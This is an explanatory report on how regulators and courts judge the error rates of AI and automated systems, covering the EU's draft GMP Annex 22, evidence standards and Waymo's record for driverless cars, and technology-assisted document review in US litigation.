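Staff in drug factories inspect vials for cracks and floating particles, and they grade every deviation from procedure by how much harm it could do. AI models can help with both jobs, and as with medical images, a manufacturer can measure how often a model is right. In July 2025 European regulators published draft guidance on using such models. It would allow models that make mistakes at a known rate, but it would exclude from critical work any model that might give different answers to the same input.

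The guidance is Annex 22 to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which cover how companies make medicines and document the work. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. According to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the group was revising an older annex on computerised systems when it decided to write a separate one for AI. The draft also matters to companies elsewhere that export medicines to the EU, because they have to follow EU GMP.

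### What the draft allows

PIC/S's six-page *Annex 22* covers "critical applications", in which a model directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models in these applications should be deterministic and static, meaning that they do not keep learning during use. *Annex 22* concludes that manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, for critical work. They may use them for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

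A deterministic model can still be wrong, and most of the annex is about measuring its errors. Before testing begins, an expert in the manufacturing process should approve acceptance criteria for measures such as sensitivity and specificity, and a description of the model's task that includes rare kinds of input. The test data should cover every relevant subgroup, such as each factory site or type of defect. If a manufacturer leaves out some of the data or misses a criterion, it has to document and justify that.

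Under the strictest clauses, developers should never have had access to the test data, which should stay in a single repository that logs every access. A model can score well on cases it was trained on by reproducing the answers. Manufacturers should also record how many times they have used each test set, because repeated use inflates scores. Suppose a team tests twenty versions of a model on the same 200 defective vials, and every version has a true detection rate of 92%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 95% by luck.

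### A better score that does not show "no decrease"

Under Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", a manufacturer should set a model's acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The manufacturer therefore has to know how well its inspectors perform now. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, a commentary from the industry side, Drapeau (2026) points out that most organisations have never measured this.

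Suppose a manufacturer finds that its inspectors catch 92% of defective vials, and it sets the criterion for the model at 92%. In a test on 200 defective vials, the model catches 188, or 94%, and passes. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 97%, so the model may well be worse than the inspectors. A model that truly catches only 90% of defects would pass about one such test in five.

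| Defective vials in the test | Caught | Score | 95% confidence interval | Whole interval above 92%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 188 | 94% | 89.8% to 96.5% | No |
| 200 | 192 | 96% | 92.3% to 98.0% | Yes |
| 750 | 705 | 94% | 92.1% to 95.5% | Yes |

The draft does not specify whether the score or the whole interval has to reach the criterion. Clause 5.2 calls for enough test data to give "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no figure. On a literal reading, clause 4.3 governs only the level at which the manufacturer sets the criterion, so 188 out of 200 would pass.

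Requiring the whole interval to be above 92% would protect patients better, but a model exactly as good as the inspectors would then fail 97.5% of the time, however many vials the manufacturer tested. Even a model that truly catches 94% would need a test with about 1,300 defective vials to have an 80% chance of passing. Defective vials are scarce in a well-run factory, and the drafters advise against using generative AI to make artificial test data.

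The Swedish mammography trial dealt with the same difficulty by setting in advance how much worse the new arrangement was allowed to be. If the drug manufacturer accepted a margin of three percentage points, it would have to rule out a detection rate below 89%, and 188 detections out of 200 would do that. The final annex would be clearer if it allowed a margin and required manufacturers to justify it, but the heading "No decrease" would then need to change.

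The inspectors' 92% is also an estimate. If it came from 184 catches in 200 vials, their true rate could be between about 87% and 95%, and the model's true rate could be between three points lower than theirs and seven points higher. Results for subgroups are even less certain. A model that catches all 20 cracked vials in the test could still be missing one cracked vial in seven.

Under clause 9.2, the manufacturer should consider having a model return "undecided" when its confidence score is very low, which in practice passes the item to a person. If the model in the example returned "undecided" for the 12 vials it missed, it would score 100% on the remaining 188. The share of defects caught would then depend on whether an inspector spotted those 12, so the acceptance criteria ought to state how undecided items count.

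### Reviewing more in exchange for testing less

Two clauses let a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. Under clause 3.3, the manufacturer should then write the operator's responsibility into the description of the model's task and monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, it should keep records of the reviews, and in more critical processes the operator may have to check every output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a trade between testing and human review. He considers the review harder, since companies are used to validating software but have seldom had to prove that a human reviewer is consistent.

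Relying on human review in place of some testing has another weakness. Reviewers of a very accurate model can add more mistakes than they remove, and a manufacturer that has tested too little may not know how accurate its model is.

Bhandari describes an error that reviewing outputs one at a time failed to catch. A European client had built an AI tool to classify deviations, the industry's term for departures from procedure. The tool read a description of the incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions and proposed a risk level, and the quality team approved each proposal. During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared the results by site and noticed that one site's deviations were always rated low or medium risk, although some should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When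 a description didn't contain words from that data, such as "sterile", the tool rated the deviation low, or medium at most.

Each rating had looked plausible to the people approving it, because a medium rating for one packaging fault is unremarkable and the reviewer's screen doesn't show that the site has never had a high one. If one deviation in ten is normally high risk, a run of 60 without any would happen by chance less than once in 500 times. The packaging site might really have had fewer serious deviations, but such a run would justify a closer look.

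Testing by subgroup would have helped, and the draft lists geographical site as one way to define subgroups. Another clause calls for manufacturers to monitor whether a model's inputs still resemble those it was tested for, which would also have flagged a problem. More careful reading of each output would probably have helped little. A manufacturer that used clause 3.3 to cut back on subgroup testing would be giving up a check that finds this kind of error for one that doesn't. Bhandari's client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

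### Whether identical answers matter

The drafters gave no reasons for excluding models whose answers vary. The best evidence of their concerns is a list of questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, which EMA sent to experts before a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA asked whether guardrails, meaning automatic checks that block or flag bad outputs, can reliably stop invented data and incorrect recommendations. It asked about processes in which a fault is hard to detect but could seriously harm patients, and about models that change after testing. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

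These are serious worries, but few of them are about variation. A model that invents a test result is just as dangerous if it invents the same one every time. The draft would also exclude a language model by name even if an engineer had switched off its random choice of words. A deterministic model can still treat the same vial inconsistently, because two photographs of it are never quite identical and the model may accept one and reject the other.

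Variation can even be useful. A deterministic model that misses 6% of defective vials would miss the same ones if it processed the same images again. If a probabilistic model also missed 6%, but completely at random, a second pass would cut its misses to 0.36%, though it would also reject more good vials. Real probabilistic models would gain less from a second pass because they repeat many of their mistakes.

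When a deterministic model makes an error, an investigator can run it again on the same image, get the same wrong answer and look for the cause. Testing is also simpler because each item needs only one run, whereas the manufacturer would need to run a variable model several times on each item to learn how much its answers change. That is a reason to ask for more testing of variable models, but it seems a weak reason to exclude them.

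Drapeau makes the industry's case by pointing out that drug companies already control processes that vary. Potency tests that use living cells, for example, give somewhat different results each time, so companies measure that variation, set limits and keep monitoring it. People vary even more, and GMP deals with that through training, written procedures and checks on performance, with a named person accountable for each important decision.

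The comparison with potency tests is a good argument against banning models only because their outputs vary. It is less convincing as an argument that language models are ready for critical work, because a laboratory can estimate in advance how far a potency test's result is likely to be off. Drapeau accepts much of this, and attributes the difficulty to a combination of varying answers, training data that can't be inspected, unreliable signs of confidence, and changes controlled by the supplier.

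Regulators have been reconsidering the ban. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many commenters on the draft opposed a categorical ban on language models and favoured risk-based rules. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters had to decide whether to judge models by their effect on product quality and patient safety rather than by whether they are deterministic.

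The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. The working group planned to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026, according to ECA Academy's summary in *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November, when Bhandari's article appeared, and Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* listed it among "works in progress" on 25 November.

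### Four clauses that language models strain

Even without the ban, language models would have trouble with the rest of the annex. Drapeau identifies four difficulties, two of which look easier to solve than the others.

A company that buys a language model usually can't inspect its training data, so it can't show that its test cases, or documents very like them, weren't in it. Drapeau calls independence of the test data "unprovable" for this reason. That seems too strong, because the draft lets a manufacturer collect its test data after training has finished. A deviation report written in November cannot have been in the training data of a model completed that June. The company would need fresh reports whenever the supplier retrained the model, which is expensive but possible.

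Change control is difficult when the model runs on a supplier's computers. The supplier may alter the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters, and the manufacturer may not find out that its test results no longer apply. The manufacturer can require notice of changes in its contract, or run a model with openly available parameters on its own machines and freeze it there. The problem therefore comes more from how companies buy language models than from how the models work.

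Explanations are harder to provide. During testing, manufacturers should record which features of the input led to each result, for instance with a heat map showing the part of a photograph that made the model reject a vial. An expert can then see whether the model responded to a crack or a reflection. A language model will explain its answer in words, but the explanation is also model output and may not describe how the model reached the answer. Drapeau warns that a plausible story can be worse than no explanation, because it can make people more confident than the evidence justifies.

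Confidence scores can also be harder to check for a language model than for an image classifier. The "undecided" output is useful only if the model's score is low when the model is likely to be wrong. A manufacturer can check this for an image classifier by comparing its scores with its results. A language model calculates how probable each next word is, and a false sentence can consist entirely of probable words. If the model only has to choose between "accept" and "reject", the manufacturer can check its scores in the same way. If it writes a paragraph on the likely cause of a contamination, there may be no single score to check, and experts may disagree about whether the paragraph is right.

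The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the task. Drapeau contrasts finding and summarising earlier deviations that may be related, for a person to investigate, with determining the probable cause of a new one. The same model could do both from the same records, but the second requires much stronger evidence. A rule that specified the task and the evidence required would distinguish between these uses better than a rule about randomness.

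Drapeau proposes testing the person and the model together, as drug companies already test staff and the room they work in for sterile filling. Staff carry out the whole filling process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug, and any microbes that get in will grow. The staff and the room pass or fail together, because a good room cannot make up for poor technique. For AI, a reviewer would qualify to use one version of one system for one task, and would have to show, for example, that they can spot an invented reference when short of time.

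This fits the evidence from medical imaging, where the accuracy of a doctor and an AI together was hard to predict from the accuracy of either alone. It would also take a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of a certain kind of error, a company would have to plant about 60 such errors, and the reviewer would have to catch them all. The company might have to repeat the test for each reviewer after every significant update. Drapeau also concedes that a reviewer sees only the finished text and may be unable to tell how it went wrong.

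### The FDA's warning letter

American regulators have not proposed a similar ban. In a draft from January 2025, the FDA suggested seven steps for companies to assess whether a model is credible enough for a particular use. In April 2026, it showed how existing rules apply to a manufacturer that relies on AI without checking it.

The warning letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), followed an October 2025 inspection of a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, the documents that define how to make each product. The FDA told the owner that anyone using AI to help write such documents must review them for accuracy and compliance with GMP. By failing to do so, the company broke a long-standing rule that makes its quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures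 and specifications.

That rule applies no matter who or what wrote the document, so the AI's accuracy rate made no difference. The company must properly review each document. If it put a specification into use unread, it would break the rule even if the specification happened to be correct. If the company resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation.

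Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) notes that earlier FDA warning letters about AI dealt with whether an AI product was a medical device. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter did not mean that the agency opposed AI. It would be hard to draw a broader lesson about AI from this factory, because investigators also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The company had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent the letter.

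According to the letter, investigators told the owner that the company had distributed drugs without process validation, the legally required work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. The owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. Reading every document the agent produced might not have revealed this omission error, because the problem was work that nobody had done. To catch it, someone had to know the law independently and check the whole operation against it. The FDA told the company that if it resumes production, a qualified consultant should audit the entire operation before the company tries to settle its compliance status with the agency.

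## Automated driving and the proof of very low failure rates

Showing that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes an enormous amount of driving, because human drivers in the United States travel tens of millions of miles for every death. The developer can't collect fatal crashes the way a drug manufacturer can collect a few hundred more defective vials when it needs more evidence about a model. A good average safety record also isn't enough, because traffic rules apply on every trip, and a car that rarely injures anyone can still break them.

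### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. This sets a comparative standard higher than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

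The Department for Transport published its draft principles in June 2026, in a consultation titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act allows a level "equivalent to" or "higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the draft adopts the first. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, behaving predictably and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The consultation ran until 9 September, and in late 2026 the principles are still a draft, although the standard they apply is already law. According to BIBA (2026), the British Insurance Brokers' Association, the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

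The draft contains no numerical target, although some respondents asked for one, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department replied that British deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met such a target. Collision rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces' records have been unreliable. In any case, ministers would get the collision figures only after they had allowed the vehicle onto the road.

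The British department proposes to judge behaviour instead, much as a driving examiner does. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane keeping, where the standard would be a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This inference is the weakest step in the draft. A short driving test works for people partly because an examiner can assume so much about them, such as that they can recognise a child in fancy dress. A machine may pass the same test and then fail at something no examiner thought to include.

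International rules use almost the same standard. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving, and GlobalAutoRegs gives its number as 185. The British department expected it to take effect in early 2027. According to the formal notice to governments (UN, 2026), it will then apply in every country that belongs to the underlying agreement and has not objected or opted out. The United States does not belong to that agreement.

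### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as an independent trial, so the 3/p rule applies with p set to the human death rate, 1.09 divided by 100 million. For 95% confidence that a fleet's true rate is below the human one, the number of miles without a death must be:

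n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. If one person died along the way, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

The distance required also depends on how dangerous human drivers are. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate for 2022 at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which reduces the requirement to about 224 million miles because people were driving worse. Britain has only about five deaths per billion vehicle miles, so the same proof there would take about 600 million miles. If careful and competent drivers had half the average death rate, proving that a system matched them would take 1.2 billion.

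All these figures assume that the cars kill nobody, which would require them to be much safer than human drivers or very lucky. If a fleet's true death rate was close to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it was safer at all.

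Less serious crashes are easier to study because they happen more often. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate below the American average. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, judged that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity events. A low rate of minor crashes is encouraging, but the mistakes that cause them may differ from those that cause fatal crashes.

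### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets a much stricter target. American and European regulators require any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. They derived this from the accident record, in which airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million hours. Faults in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators divided that rate among about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, which left one in a billion for each. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, American roads have about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving. The limit for a single kind of aircraft failure is therefore about 270 times lower than the death rate from all causes on the road.

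Manufacturers cannot show such a rate by flying, because three billion hours without a failure would take one aircraft about 340,000 years, or 10,000 aircraft 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method removes the need for such long testing of software.

Engineers can also record how failures become rarer as they fix bugs, and extend the trend. This takes about as long as testing the system directly, because the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause failures and engineers have to wait for them to appear.

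Another approach is redundancy. Suppose that three teams write separate programs for the same job, each program fails once in 10,000 runs, and the aircraft follows the majority. If the failures are independent, at least two programs will fail on the same run about three times in 100 million. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) compared 27 programs written to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers would again have to test for an impossibly long time to check that failures are independent at very low rates.

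Their argument shows that nobody can measure the safety of aircraft software by running it and counting failures, not that the software is unsafe. Aviation regulators therefore rely on evidence about how developers wrote and checked a program, and demand more evidence where a fault could do more harm. That approach is harder to apply to a neural network trained on driving data, because its developers can't trace each parameter back to a written requirement.

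### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The developer breaks the overall claim into claims about individual hazards. A claim that a car will stop for pedestrians at night might rest on track tests, simulations and an analysis of what happens if a camera fails. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to produce a safety case and to have a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and handling risks. These procedures must cover cars already on the road.

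Before Waymo releases new software, it uses a safety case whose overall claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", and it judges the evidence against acceptance criteria. Some of the evidence on deaths comes from simulations in which researchers reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation is a good way to study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen, but reconstructions of human drivers' crashes leave out any new kinds of crash that driverless cars may have.

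A safety case sets out each step of its argument, so reviewers can see which conclusions rest on measurements and which on assumptions. It cannot provide a measured failure rate of one in a billion, because combining the evidence into such a figure would require the independence that Butler and Finelli said nobody could verify. It can also miss hazards that the developer did not think of. Developers have an interest in finding their own argument convincing, so the reviewers should be people who gain nothing from the car's release.

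### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for their rates of many kinds of crash to be compared directly with human rates. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table uses the crash rates published by Waymo. The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes those rates imply, roughly 3, 80 and 183, and treat the human rate as exact.

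| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did over the same distance, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 injury crashes compared with 169 for human drivers. These figures include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

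Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the places where the company's cars operate. They counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the cars were using, which excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where the cars drive most. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. Ignoring this would make a driverless fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

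Police never hear about many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report all of its own. The researchers therefore raised the human rate in the "any injury" row, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still have been about 74%. They did not adjust the other two rows, which probably understate Waymo's advantage.

Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there. Drivers no better than average would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

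Outside researchers have found similar results overall. Webull reported on a study led by Eric Teoh, which found that automated cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Their rate in Austin was 4% worse than that of human drivers, but Teoh said the sample there was too small for a firm conclusion. A study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

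Quartz (2026) lists other objections, including that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that the worst crashes are too rare to judge. The benchmark is also not adjusted for time of day, and none of the five cities gets much snow. An average can hide situations in which the cars do worse. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of automated vehicles in general, which found that they had fewer accidents than human drivers in most matched situations, but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk and about twice as many when turning.

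The biggest gap in the evidence for the British standard is that Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers. The company would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The data therefore bear more directly on the Act's second aim, safer roads overall, than on its first. They are still fairly good evidence for the first, because careful drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo, which seems unlikely when careless drivers also run into them.

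Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test its rate of fatal crashes. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, the roads are comparable and the system stays the same. Waymo's total combines many software releases.

### Passing stopped school buses

In Texas, as in other American states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. The duty applies every time, so a high average rate of compliance does not satisfy it.

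Waymo's cars began illegally passing stopped school buses after a software release dated 20 August 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, explains the cause. The software already had a feature to stop the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, when some cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, the software calculated that they were in its way, and they drove on. Waymo found the fault in October and installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 police citations. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

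None of the cars hit anyone, so the fault added nothing to the crash figures. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, says in the Webull report that crash data can miss unsafe behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) records that Waymo, when it announced the recall, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The company's safety board had also looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before deciding on the recall, but neither comparison removed the need for it.

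A regulator has good reason to respond more strongly when a Waymo car passes a bus than when a person does. A fine deals with one careless driver, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so thousands of them may make the same mistake at a bus stop.

The fix did not end the violations. Austin's school district had counted 24 by 20 January 2026, the latest on 12 January (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). On 9 November the regulator opened an investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Schools in Atlanta have recorded six more. Waymo replied that it has received no citation over a school bus since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA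 ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time.

Compliance with one rule is much easier to test than a death rate, because testers can stage the situation. If a car met 3,000 stopped school buses and waited for all of them, that would show with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than one in a thousand. But staged encounters have to resemble the awkward real ones, with several lanes and other cars driving past. Waymo tested its software on Austin's school buses in December, and its cars still passed stopped buses on the road in January.

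Restricting when and where the cars drive can protect people sooner. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children usually travel to and from school, and Topka, who heads the regulator's defects office, asked the company whether it would. In two later recalls, Waymo did accept limits while it worked on new software. According to NHTSA, it added weather restrictions after cars risked driving into standing water, and restricted freeway driving after cars risked entering closed construction zones.

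Under Britain's Act, ministers can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "legally", which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Regulators can still investigate and penalise particular failures after authorisation. This approach seems sensible because no driver, human or automated, can guarantee never to break a rule, and requiring perfection would keep every vehicle off the road, but each breach can still show that something needs repair. Ministers have yet to say how low a risk is acceptable, and the number of breaches will grow with the fleet even if the rate stays the same. Claims Journal notes reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, five times as many as it has now.

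### Drivers who supervise and workers who answer

Many cars on sale have partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when the car makes a mistake.

In April 2024 the US regulator closed an investigation of Autopilot that had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. In 109 crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. Many drivers therefore failed to respond to dangers in plain view, but the figures don't measure what share of Autopilot's mistakes drivers catch, because they leave out cases in which the driver took over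 in time to prevent a crash.

Professional supervisors can fail in the same way. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone until about a second before the impact.

Such lapses are consistent with the finding that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Radiologists can take time over each image, but a driver may go thousands of miles without having to correct the car and then have only a few seconds to do it. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to make them better at keeping drivers attentive. Within months the regulator was investigating whether the recall had worked, because crashes continued.

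Drivers can also make things worse by intervening. In 111 of the Autopilot crashes, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that a driver overrode a more advanced Tesla system. The override alone does not show that the car would have avoided the crash if the driver had not intervened.

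Waymo's remote workers help when a car contacts them about an unusual situation it needs help interpreting, rather than supervising the driving continuously. Nobody has to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, but the arrangement works only if the car requests help when it should and the worker answers correctly. The car may never request help if it misinterprets a situation with high confidence.

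NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident on 12 January 2026 in which a remote worker gave an automated car the wrong answer. The car, an empty Waymo in Austin, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Several human drivers went past. The car sent the remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt, and the board had not yet determined the probable cause.

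In the error-after-review formula, this counts as a right answer that the reviewer changed to a wrong one, because the car had stopped correctly and would have obeyed the law by staying stopped. Waymo points out that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practices, but such an audit does not establish how often the workers give wrong answers.

Waiting for a stopped school bus delays the car by a minute or so, while passing one could kill a child. It would therefore make sense for the software to require a second worker's agreement before driving on, or to keep the car stopped while its cameras detect flashing lights. Waymo could also measure the workers' error rate by mixing recordings of stopped school buses into the real requests they receive, as researchers did with mammograms.

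## Document searches, citations and software evidence in US courts

In a US lawsuit, a lawyer who searches a million emails for documents to give the other side may miss thousands of relevant ones without breaking any rule, but a judge can fine the same lawyer for citing one case that doesn't exist. If either side offers a software result as evidence, the judge will consider the software's error rate along with several other factors.

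### Searching documents for the other side

Before a civil trial, in a stage called discovery, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each response to certify that they made a reasonable inquiry. The duty is one of reasonable care, so missing a document does not by itself breach it.

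In technology-assisted review, or TAR, lawyers use software to decide which documents people need to read. They first read a random sample to estimate how many documents are relevant. They label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from the labels and ranks the rest. The lawyers correct some of its rankings and retrain it, usually several times, and then choose a cut-off. They normally read the documents above the cut-off before handing them over. They read only a random sample of those below it, to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed.

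In 2012, in *Da Silva Moore*, a federal court in New York became the first American court to approve technology-assisted review (TAR). According to Decover, a legal software vendor, the approved protocol had a first sample of 2,399 documents, seven rounds of training and a final sample of the discarded documents. The plaintiffs objected that the technology lacked generally accepted reliability standards. The judge replied that no review method can guarantee perfection, and compared TAR with the lawyers that firms hire to read documents, who are known to be inconsistent. In 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, the same judge treated the use of TAR as settled law.

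### Testing the discarded documents

Suppose that software finds 18,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 others. Lawyers read a random sample of 2,400 discards and find 12 relevant ones. The share of discards that are relevant, which lawyers call the elusion rate, is therefore about 0.5%. In the whole pile, that implies about 4,500 missed documents. Recall, the share of relevant documents that the software found, is:

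18,000 / (18,000 + 4,500) = 80%

This estimate depends on just 12 documents. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.26% to 0.87%, so the software may have missed between 2,300 and 7,850 documents, and recall could be between roughly 70% and 89%. A larger sample narrows the range but takes longer to read.

| Discards sampled | Relevant ones found | Reading time at one minute each | Estimated recall | 95% confidence interval |
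|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 10 hours | 80% | 58% to 95% |
| 2,400 | 12 | 40 hours | 80% | 70% to 89% |
| 9,600 | 48 | 160 hours | 80% | 75% to 84% |

If the two sides had agreed on a minimum recall of 75%, the recall estimated from the sample of 2,400 would meet it, but its confidence interval would extend well below 75%. Neither Rule 26(g) nor any of the leading rulings sets a minimum recall.

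The elusion rate can be misleading without the number of relevant documents found. If the software had found only 4,500 relevant documents, the same 0.5% would mean it had missed half of all the relevant ones.

The calculation also assumes that the lawyers reading the sample recognise every relevant document. Only one discard in 200 is relevant, so they may overlook some, as radiologists do with rare cancers. If they missed 30% of the relevant documents in the sample, the true number would be about 17 and recall would be about 74%. A law firm could check for this by mixing into the sample some documents it knows are relevant.

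Recall also counts every relevant document equally, although a single memo may decide a lawsuit. If the software discarded that memo, a sample of 2,400 would have about one chance in 375 of including it. The test can therefore estimate how many documents the software missed, but it is a poor way to check whether the most important one was among them. The lawyers should at least read the 12 documents, because 12 copies of a lunch invitation would be much less worrying than 12 emails between executives.

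### Review by language models

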